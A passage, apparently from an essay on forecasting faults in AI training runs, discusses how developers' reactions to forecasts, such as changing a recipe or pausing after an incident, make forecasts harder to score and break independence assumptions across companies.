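which gives x = 0.4. An announcement of 40% leads to the safeguard 40% of the time and so to a 40% chance of the fault. In reality, nobody knows a developer's reactions this precisely, and they have nothing to do with the statistics of training runs.

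Developers' reactions also make forecasts harder to score. If a forecaster gives the present recipe an 80% chance of producing a fault, and the developer changes the recipe and gets a sound model, that result shouldn't count against the forecast. The simplest rule is to score a forecast only when the recipe stays the same, but this would leave few tests of alarming forecasts, because developers will tend to change recipes after those and keep them after reassuring ones. A developer could fill part of this gap by training small models with the abandoned recipe and checking whether the fault appears as often as the forecaster had predicted for models of that size.

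Reactions can affect the trend across developers too. The calculation for the four companies assumed that their failures were independent. If an incident at one company leads the others to pause, or a government requires them all to, the failures are no longer independent and the best score can stop rising for a while. A forecaster who extends the trend is therefore also forecasting what companies and governments will do.
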